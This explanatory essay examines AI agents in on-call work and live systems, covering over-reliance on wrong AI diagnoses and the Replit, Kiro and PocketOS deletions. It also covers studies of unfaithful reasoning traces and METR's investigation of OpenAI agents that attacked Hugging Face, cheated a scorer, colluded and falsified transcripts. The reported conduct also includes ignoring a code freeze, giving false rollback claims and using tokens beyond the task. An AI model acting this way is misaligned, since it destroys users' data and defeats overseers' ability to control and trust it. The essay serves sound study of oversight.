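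Explanations don't always help in this way. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A list of numbers makes it easy to catch an invented fact, but it would not have exposed the mistake about the lost cache. The requests really had doubled, so an engineer could have checked every number and still bought more servers.

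### Can a wrong diagnosis narrow the search?

Older alarms gave an engineer a number or a short message. A language model gives a whole argument in fluent prose, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies as a reason its advice seems more credible. The argument may also be partly true. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which tested models on written incident reports, found that they often restated the visible effect and missed the cause. One model correctly said that file uploads were failing, but blamed a vague problem with a "backend service, API, or database" when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. An engineer who can see that uploads are failing may trust the rest of the answer too much.

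An agent's diagnosis can give engineers a frame before they have looked at anything themselves. This could do lasting harm if engineers find it as hard to switch frames as Landman and colleagues think surprised pilots do.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) analysed 24 screen recordings of programmers repairing faulty code with the help of a language model. The researchers describe a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggested a wrong fix, the programmer tried it, it failed, and the programmer kept trying to repair it. This typically happened on the hardest tasks, and after several rounds participants usually still didn't understand the cause of the bug. Some submitted small variations of the model's code in the hope that one would pass.

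How people use an AI model seems to affect how well they debug. In *Who's the Leader?* (2025), novices debugging machine-learning code who asked ChatGPT for general guidance and followed it tended to do worse than those who asked specific questions to support their own plan. But the novices without a plan may have been weaker at debugging to begin with.

One safeguard is to ask a second model. Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described doing this when stuck and short of time, but found that the models "kept giving similar answers". Somarouthu's team puts difficult judgements to models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence, which seems sensible. Agreement is less informative because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

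These studies make it plausible that a wrong diagnosis narrows an engineer's search, but the participants were students and programmers rather than on-call engineers in an outage. Palcuie's remark about new colleagues is closer to the real setting, though it is one person's observation. A wrong diagnosis could narrow a team's search more than an individual's. The Etsy engineers considered five hypotheses between them, and a group that starts by reading the same diagnosis might come up with fewer.

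A good experiment would give engineers the same outage with a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none, and record which causes they investigated and how soon they gave up a false lead. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) used part of this design. Developers worked on four faults in AI models, two with a tool's diagnosis and two without. For three of the four faults, the tool's diagnosis gave the right category but the wrong root cause. Because each person worked on only two faults in each condition, the researchers treated the difference between the conditions as a rough estimate rather than a test.

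### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

At Amazon, bad advice from an AI tool contributed to an incident. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours.

In its own statement, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The statement doesn't identify the incident, so it may or may not have been the six-hour outage.

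The reporting suggests a larger role for AI. The Financial Times reported that a document for an internal Amazon meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon disputes the coverage and points out that the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon's description of the cause is hard to accept as it stands. Weak safeguards may explain why the damage spread, but the engineer was acting on the tool's advice, so the advice was one of several contributors. It's less clear whether this was automation bias, because Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer tried to check the advice, or even whether the advice concerned a diagnosis. Someone who read the old wiki directly could have made the same mistake, but a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and an AI tool's answer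 may leave that date out.

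## What happens when AI agents change live systems unexpectedly

The Amazon engineer who followed an AI tool's bad advice knew what had changed because the engineer had made the change. When an agent makes the change itself, the people responsible may learn of it only from the damage. This happened at least three times between July 2025 and April 2026, at Replit, Amazon and a small company called PocketOS. In each case an agent reportedly deleted part of a live system, and the people involved still disagree about some of what happened.

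### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building a web app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which he expected to stop the agent from changing anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

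Lemkin's posts, reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), show that he discovered the loss when he returned to the project after a break. The agent told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. When Lemkin tried it later, it worked. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known then what he had since learned.

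He also couldn't take a table full of records as proof that the real ones had survived. He had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and he later described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable", so the deletion is well established. The events leading up to it are less clear because Lemkin did not publish his full prompts. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but it had also been wrong about the rollback, so its explanation of its actions is weak evidence.

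Masad said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. This is a better safeguard than a freeze because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

### Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times reported the Amazon case two months after it happened. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) said that AWS engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and that a system used by customers was then down for 13 hours. The report relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the agent had chosen to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it.

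Amazon confirmed a "brief" interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their AWS spending, but did not say how long it lasted. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

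Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment. The access made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain the decision to delete. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* cites a Financial Times report in which a senior AWS employee said engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". If that is accurate, the agent's choice and the loose permissions both contributed.

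AWS told Capacity that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action (*AWS outage linked to its own AI tools*, 2026), but its statement doesn't say whether someone had changed that setting or approved the deletion. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

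The engineers presumably expected a repair that would leave the service running. Amazon's statement doesn't cover when the engineers noticed the problem or how they worked out what the agent had done, so the case is poor evidence of how people diagnose such failures. It does show how far the effects can spread, because, as Wang and colleagues observe, the people who lost the service had never interacted with the agent.

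### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

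The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

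Crane noticed the deletion and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He knew what the agent had deleted, but not how much of it he could recover. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

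The data had survived. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery. He had therefore worked for a whole weekend while misunderstanding the damage. Any bookings the firms had entered into the old copy would presumably have needed merging with the recovered data.

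*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls this a 30-hour outage. But Crane used "30+ hours" to describe how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were already operating again from the old backup by then, so the outage may have been shorter.

Crane and Railway agree that the command needed no confirmation, but they disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says narrower ones were available, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but commands sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands.

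### Controls whose limits people couldn't see

Railway's 48-hour delay worked as designed, but it covered only one of the ways to delete a volume. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied 30 episodes involving coding agents and found that problems of this kind were the most common. Yan searched public problem reports filed by users of Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The final search returned 1,161 reports. Yan screened 106 and reconstructed the 30 episodes from those that qualified, reading the full discussions and, for some, the products' source code.

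For each episode, Yan compared what the person had relied on with what the software enforced. Some people had set up a rule that software was supposed to enforce, others had written an instruction that a model might or might not follow, and one had got used to how the agent behaved. Yan found that people treated all these as a single boundary, although some were much stronger than others.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
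|---|---|---|
| A control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The person relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see old notes before the agent deleted them, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
| The person didn't know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved code changes |
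| A control that the person understood correctly did not hold | 3 | The agent deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code) despite rules against it |

In the top row's case, a Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The product instructed its agent to prefer typed commands for reading and editing files, but the rules didn't load when the agent used those commands. One such edit put an invisible character into a file. By the time the user noticed days later, the backups contained the damaged file, so restoring from them brought the damage back.

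In the bottom row, a Gemini CLI user had written 14 rules against dangerous commands and confirmed that the product listed all 14 as active. The agent then deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the software loaded the rules but didn't apply them to typed commands.

Yan concludes from the 17-to-3 split that making existing controls more reliable would not fix most of these failures, and that people would need to see what each control covers. The distinction is useful, but the numbers depend on a judgement about what counts as broken. Someone who had read that rules in a subfolder apply to that subfolder could reasonably say that the rules failed. Yan counts them as working because the code that loaded them worked as designed.

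In three episodes, the same problem also led the software to block an action that the user had clearly authorised. One group of Codex users had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it still couldn't delete files they had chosen. A hidden setting overrode the visible one, and the only explanation users saw was "blocked by policy".

### Noticing, stopping and recovering

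None of the 30 reports describes anyone noticing a problem before the agent's action began. This is partly because Yan included only episodes with a consequential action or change in the agent's state, which probably excluded cases where someone spotted a bad command and refused it. People noticed during the action in nine episodes, after it but before further effects in five, and only after damage in 16. This split is more informative, since even people who were present often missed the chance to limit the damage.

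Stopping the agent often did less than people expected. Their interventions fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. Nobody tried to intervene in five, and the outcome is unknown in three. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits the user hadn't requested. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to reverse its changes, without checking for unsaved work that the command could destroy. A Codex user pressed "Continue" after a safety block and hit the same block again, and the logs record 15 identical terminations.

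In another Codex case, one part of the software reported an error although another part had already completed the change. Retrying was a natural reaction to the error message, but it created duplicate work. An on-call engineer could make the same mistake with a payment or a database update.

To recover, people also had to work out which record to believe. In one group of Codex reports, users resumed an interrupted task and the screen showed an old point in the conversation, as if later work had disappeared. That work was still on the disk, but users who trusted the screen could have repeated it. Users traced the fault to the way the program read its saved records, and Yan confirmed their explanation in the source code. If a usage figure was stored as a decimal, such as 82.0, the program skipped that record and reused a number it had already assigned, and the displayed history stopped advancing.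 A code fix prevents new cases but doesn't repair histories that are already stuck.

In the 19 episodes with a documented recovery, the recovery work was light in one, moderate in 11, and high or extreme in seven. The other 11 reports don't describe any recovery work. People who reported changing their habits afterwards tended to replace instructions with checks they could inspect, such as a program that examines each edit before it is made.

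Yan derives three design requirements from the cases:

- Show where a permission applies. When people hand over a task, they should be able to see what enforces each limit, which actions it covers and what can switch it off.
- Make the result of stopping visible. The interface should distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones, and a retry should not repeat a change that already went through.
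- State which state a recovery restores. Before someone presses "Continue", they should see what the agent will do again, and whether the recovery affects only the conversation or also the files and outside systems.

These would have helped at PocketOS, where Crane couldn't see what the token allowed or which backups still existed. But Yan presents them as proposals to test, and nobody has yet shown that people using such an interface notice problems sooner.

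The study has other substantial limits. One researcher coded every episode, with an AI assistant proposing some of the codes, and skipped a planned check of the coding's consistency. Yan deliberately picked well-documented cases, so the counts can't show how often these failures happen or which product is safest. The only evidence for 12 of the 30 episodes is the user's account. Yan stopped reading while still finding new kinds of fault, so the list is probably incomplete.

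### Do the three conditions still hold?

The table checks the cases above against the three conditions that made surprises most likely in cockpits.

| Case | Acted without a new instruction | Gap in the person's mental model | Weak feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, during a freeze | Lemkin expected the freeze to hold | He found the loss only when he returned |
| Kiro | Apparently, within a task that engineers had given it | Probably, since somebody had misconfigured its access | Unknown |
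| PocketOS | Yes | Crane didn't know what the token could do | The command needed no confirmation, and surviving backups looked lost |
| Claude Code safety rules | It chose how to edit the files | The user didn't know when the rules loaded | The user couldn't see that they hadn't loaded |
| Gemini CLI deletion rules | Apparently, and against the user's rules | No, the user had understood the rules correctly | The listing showed the rules as active |

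The conditions fit most of these cases well, though they are broad enough to fit many harmful surprises in hindsight. The Gemini CLI case is the clearest exception. Knowing the product's documented behaviour better would not have helped that user, because the software was faulty and its display was falsely reassuring. It resembles the 737 MAX accidents, in which a component had failed and the pilots' displays did not show how the software was responding.

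An uninstructed action is also a less useful warning sign for agents than for autopilots. Pilots can watch for mode changes they did not command. People use agents to avoid specifying each step, so an agent chooses nearly every step itself. An engineer who treated each uninstructed step as a warning would have to watch nearly everything the agent does.

### What agents add

Operators have less time to supervise automation when it acts quickly. The Air Inter crew had about 43 seconds between the start of their final descent and the mountain, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. No realistic amount of watching would have caught the deletion, so either a check had to come before the command or the command had to be reversible. A person can delete a database just as fast, but they know what they typed and can start the recovery from there.

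Agents can also take actions that nobody has listed in advance. An airliner's automation has many modes, but a pilot could in principle study them all. The PocketOS agent searched files, found a token meant for something else and used it on a system outside its task. Crane could infer little about what the agent could reach from knowing that it was "in the staging environment". Operators therefore need to track what an agent can access as well as what mode it is in.

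Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervisory control mostly concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas ordinary people may give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. They analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent led the work. When agents had more autonomy, though, some failures involved irreversible actions or harmed people who had never used the agent. They conclude that a person's ability to see, stop or undo an agent's actions depends on how a company deploys the agent as well as on the underlying model. In the PocketOS case, for example, the same command would have done much less harm with a 48-hour delay.

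Agents may also pursue an ordinary goal in a way that a colleague would not. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, takes this as the main lesson of the 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents there used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections. Hochstein says engineers would call a teammate "unreasonable" for doing that to get work done. People can usually guess what a teammate tried during an outage because they would have tried something similar. Guessing this way may mislead them about what an agent did, and Hochstein expects more capable models to be harder to predict.

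### Should an agent respond first?

Hochstein was partly responding to Tane's *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), which argues that agents should take over most on-call work. Because alerts can wake engineers, Tane writes, companies set thresholds high and ignore small changes, such as an error rate that is acceptable but unusual. An agent doesn't need sleep, so a company could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty, and catch some problems before customers notice.

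In Tane's scheme, the agent investigates each alert, closes false alarms with an explanation, and fixes what it can. It pages a person only for something "genuinely novel", after collecting the evidence. Engineers would get more sleep and spend their time on problems that machines can't solve. Tane has a commercial interest because he is building a product for this, but many on-call engineers would recognise his description of being called away from dinner for an alert that didn't matter.

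Hochstein agrees that agents will often succeed, but he worries about incidents that are too complicated for them. To repair anything, an agent needs permission to act without asking, and it may use that permission before it or anyone else recognises that the problem is beyond it. It tries a repair that makes the situation worse, then tries another. People join only after several repairs have failed, and they must then diagnose both the original fault and everything the agent has done since. The agent may still be making changes while they work, and Hochstein can "even imagine the humans fighting the agents."

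Ordinary automation has already caused this kind of trouble. The Lion Air pilots repeatedly countered software that pushed the nose down, and AWS engineers in October 2025 had to switch off an automatic failover that kept removing healthy equipment. People could at least learn the pattern in those systems because each repeated one fixed response, whereas an agent can try something different each time.

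The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can tell that a problem is novel. The benchmark evidence is discouraging. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, and Palcuie found that Claude gave the same wrong explanation each time a cache failed. If an agent is confident in a wrong diagnosis, it has no reason to ask for help. Newer models may be better at this, but a high score for naming causes doesn't show that an agent can recognize when to stop.

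Abdelwahab makes a similar observation about repairs. He says that when people realise they have made a mistake, they stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He offers no measurements, and people don't always stop either, as Three Mile Island shows.

Tane and Hochstein could both be right. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, and engineers who respond first take an average of 40 minutes to resolve each, or 4,000 minutes in total. An agent resolves 95 of them in five minutes each, which adds up to 475 minutes. The other five could then last 705 minutes each, or nearly 12 hours, before the company had more downtime than before:

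(4,000 − 475) / 5 = 705

These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent could reduce a company's total downtime and still leave its engineers with a few far worse incidents. They also leave out lost data, which saved time can't replace. The engineers would be out of practice, too, if Kalache is right that routine incidents prepare people for hard ones.

How far Hochstein's fears apply also depends on what Tane means by a fix. In some passages, the agent proposes a code change and an engineer accepts or rejects it. That would prevent much of what Hochstein fears, though the fix would have to wait for a person. But Tane's diagram also allows the agent to apply a fix through automation, and he wants people to step in only when the agent is stuck. To get started, he suggests a more cautious trial, in which an agent gets read-only access to one noisy alert for two weeks and the team counts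 how often engineers reached a conclusion the agent hadn't. This is a sensible test of diagnosis on familiar problems, but it can't show what the agent would do during an unfamiliar one if it had permission to change things.

Some engineers prefer to separate permission to read a system from permission to change it. In conference slides, Papapanagiotou (2025) proposes that agents have read-only access by default. To make a change, an agent would show a preview, give a reason, and wait for a person to confirm. Companies can also let an agent decide whom to wake without letting it repair anything, so a mistake might delay a response but wouldn't delete a database. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes Claude monitoring alerts about the company's software build process and deciding whether each can wait until morning.

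### Incidents that partly fit the forecast

A wave of outages in November 2026 involved AI in a different way from the one Hochstein described. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that IT teams were rushing to patch security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the patches caused system failures.

The Kiro outage comes closer. If the AWS employee's account is right, engineers left an agent to resolve an issue on its own and it caused an outage. But there is no sign in that account of repeated failed repairs or an especially complicated original problem. At PocketOS, an agent also turned a minor fault into a serious one while trying to fix it, but it was working on a routine task rather than responding to an outage.

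*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post by johanstivenrengifo on Railway's support forum, reports that an agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database, set up a new one, and replaced the disk that held the data with an empty one. An attempt to reverse this was hampered by the lack of a backup. The user, who had asked only for a diagnosis, still had a connection error to explain and now also had a missing disk to recover. Nobody has publicly confirmed the report, and it concerns one user with about 400 megabytes of data.

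## How engineers reconstruct what an agent did

After an agent replaces a disk or deletes a database, engineers have to work out from the available records what changed, who or what changed it, what information that person or program had, and why they acted. Different records help answer each question, so a company may know to the second when a database was deleted without knowing why.

| Question | Records that help | What can go wrong |
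|---|---|---|
| What changed? | System logs, change histories, backups | Some changes bypass the log |
| Who or what changed it? | Identity records, such as logins, access tokens and approvals | People and programs share a login |
| What information did they have? | The agent's trace and prompts; a person's chat messages and the graphs they opened | The trace is incomplete, or a document has changed since |
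| Why did they act? | Written reasoning, prompts, the model version, interviews | The stated reason may not be the real one |

An agent trace is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and written reasoning. Prompts are the instructions in those inputs, including any that a developer adds to every session. The model version matters because two versions can respond differently to the same prompt.

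Agents can help answer the first question. Palcuie says Claude can search Anthropic's company-wide tracker of major changes for anything that happened around the start of an outage. He also has Claude trace a failed request through the company's systems, using an identifier that appears in all their logs. But he warns that Claude is too quick to name the root cause when it has found three possible ones.

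### A shared login

Suppose an online shop's agent and its on-call engineer share a login, shop-ops, that nobody else uses. The shop's database normally accepts up to 200 connections at a time. One night checkout slows down, and both start working on the problem.

| Time | System log | Login | Agent's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | Connection limit raised from 200 to 400 | shop-ops | Shows this command |
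| 2:19 | Payment service restarted | shop-ops | Shows the agent reading logs |
| 2:21 | No changes | None | Ends here |
| 2:23 | Connection limit lowered from 400 to 20 | shop-ops | Missing |
| 2:24 | Checkout starts rejecting customers | None | Missing |
| 2:41 | Connection limit set to 200 | shop-ops | Missing |

The engineer remembers restarting the payment service and setting the limit to 200 at the end, but not lowering it to 20.

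The log shows exactly what changed, and the trace shows that the agent raised the limit at 2:14. The trace was still complete at 2:19 and contains no restart, so the engineer must have done the restart at that time. But nobody can tell who made the damaging change at 2:23. The agent may have made it after the system stopped saving its trace, or the engineer may have tried to undo the agent's change, typed 20 instead of 200, and forgotten about it by morning.

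Investigators also can't answer the other two questions about that change, because they don't know whether to study the agent's inputs or the engineer's screen. The company can still prevent a repeat by rejecting any limit below 100, whoever enters it, but it has much less evidence for deciding whether the agent should keep its permissions.

Companies sometimes let agents use a person's access, as Amazon reportedly did with Kiro, and the logs may then not show whether the person or the agent ran a command. Giving the agent its own login would show which agent ran the command, but not who asked it to. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers for agents, along with activity logs that investigators could use to connect an agent's behaviour to a user's choices.

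### Asking the agent why

Asking an agent for its reasons is the easiest way to investigate them, but explanations such as the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked may be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to the internal process that produced its earlier answer.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested models' explanations by planting reasons in the models' written reasoning. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a reason to leave Einstein out, as if the model had written it. The reasons ranged from mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, to extreme, such as hatred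 of humans.

Across 50 questions of this kind, the expected item normally appeared in over 99% of answers. When the researchers planted a reason to leave it out, it appeared in between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason. They then asked each model why the item was missing, and the table shows how often each one gave the planted reason.

| Model | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
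|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |

When they didn't give the real reason, the models generally made up a more respectable one, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item had stayed on the list. Planted hatred of humans is also very different from anything an on-call engineer is likely to encounter. Still, the real reason was in the written reasoning, and the models often didn't report it when asked.

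*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap without tampering with the reasoning. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. A company that saves only an agent's final messages will lose a lot of evidence. But in 11.8% of cases the model mentioned the hint in neither place, so even a complete trace would not have revealed the hint's influence. The study also relied on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered.

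How much a trace reveals depends heavily on the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with various hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time across models. The overall rate was 53.9% for hints that played on models' tendency to agree with people. An on-call engineer who says "I think it's the database" could therefore sway an agent without leaving a clear sign in its reasoning.

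Tests that use planted hints may understate how useful written reasoning is in a long investigation. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models often followed simple hints without saying so, but that this mostly disappeared when the hints were complex. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found some unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than as an account of its thinking. This seems like the right way to read a trace, because an agent's notes can show which cause it was testing and which file it meant to open next, even if they omit some of what influenced it.

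There is also evidence that models' explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

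(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, it provides 5 of the possible 25 percentage points of improvement, or 20%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. That counts against the strongest version of the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*, because a model with no knowledge of its own decisions should have no such advantage.

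But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation had implied that it would let the car continue again.

People do this too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explained why they preferred one item to another by giving plausible reasons that were not the real ones. So the engineer's memory of that night at the online shop needs checking as much as the agent's account.

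An explanation is most useful when it predicts something else in the records. Suppose the shop's agent says it lowered the connection limit because a playbook recommended 20. If that is true, its trace should show it opening the playbook before it ran the command, and the playbook should contain that limit. If the trace is missing, investigators can still check the playbook, but finding the limit there wouldn't show that the agent had read it.

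### Why a rerun may turn out differently

Engineers often investigate a bug by repeating the steps that caused it, but an agent may respond differently to the same steps. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text. At zero, the model is supposed to choose the most likely option every time, but its output can still vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this to hardware effects, such as processors running many calculations at once.

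A tiny difference in what an agent writes can change whether it succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same coding task at temperature zero. The agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, or small pieces of text, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run put new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second looked more widely and succeeded.

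Some failures occur only occasionally. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), medical agents worked on the same cases several times. In each of three groups of five runs, an agent successfully ordered a referral four times. In the other run, it formatted the request incorrectly and repeated the mistake when it retried, so the order was lost. If a failure happens once in five runs, an investigator who reruns the agent three times has about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.8³ = 51%).

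More reruns would give a better estimate of how often the failure occurs. Investigators could also remove a particular document from half of the runs to see whether it makes the failure more likely. But reruns can't show what happened on the night of the failure. Conditions may also have changed, since the agent can no longer read a deleted database and the company may have replaced the model.

### Flight recorders and agent traces

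Accident investigators rely heavily on flight recorders to find out why an aircraft crashed. The recorders are built to survive the impact, and they store a known set of measurements and the sounds in the cockpit. They can still miss something important. For example, the BEA found that the recorders on Air France 447 had not stored what one of the displays was showing. Recorders capture what pilots said and did, but investigators have to infer what the pilots were thinking.

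An agent trace can contain much more than a flight recorder, including every file the agent read and pages of written reasoning. But the trace is often limited to what the company stored, and the company whose agent caused the damage may also control the evidence. Unlike an autopilot, which can't edit the flight recorder, an agent with enough access might be able to change its own records.

Accident investigation agencies such as the NTSB and the BEA have legal powers to collect evidence and publish their own findings. No equivalent agency routinely investigates AI agents, so outsiders usually depend on a company's cooperation.

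### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the largest public reconstruction of agents' behaviour so far. It covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August for the investigation.

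The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had used without permission, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the original written reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

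| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved? | About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were their instructions? | To break into test software using one specified flaw |
| What happened, and when? | Agents began using the main board on July 8, most of those active there had joined the attack by July 11, and many runs ended on July 12 |
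| How did the agents reason? | They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and knew that the attack was outside their task |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from the automated scorer |
| Did they work together? | Yes, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

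These answers are good evidence of the sequence of events and the reasons agents wrote down. They are weaker evidence of why the agents tended to act as they did. One OpenAI researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. Checking this explanation was outside the investigation's scope.

The records were incomplete. Transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed those and checked its method against 20 actions with known times. To estimate how much activity was missing, the investigators looked for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were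 only small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. For much of the investigation, METR thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a shared project. On their third visit, the investigators learned it was an agent's name.

They also couldn't question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Three people couldn't read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol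 had taken part in the incident, and METR says its staff might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis.

METR thinks a human researcher would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation as quickly without AI. The investigation's main findings seem fairly secure because thousands of messages and the transcripts support them. The individual anecdotes warrant more caution because the investigators couldn't fully check some of them.

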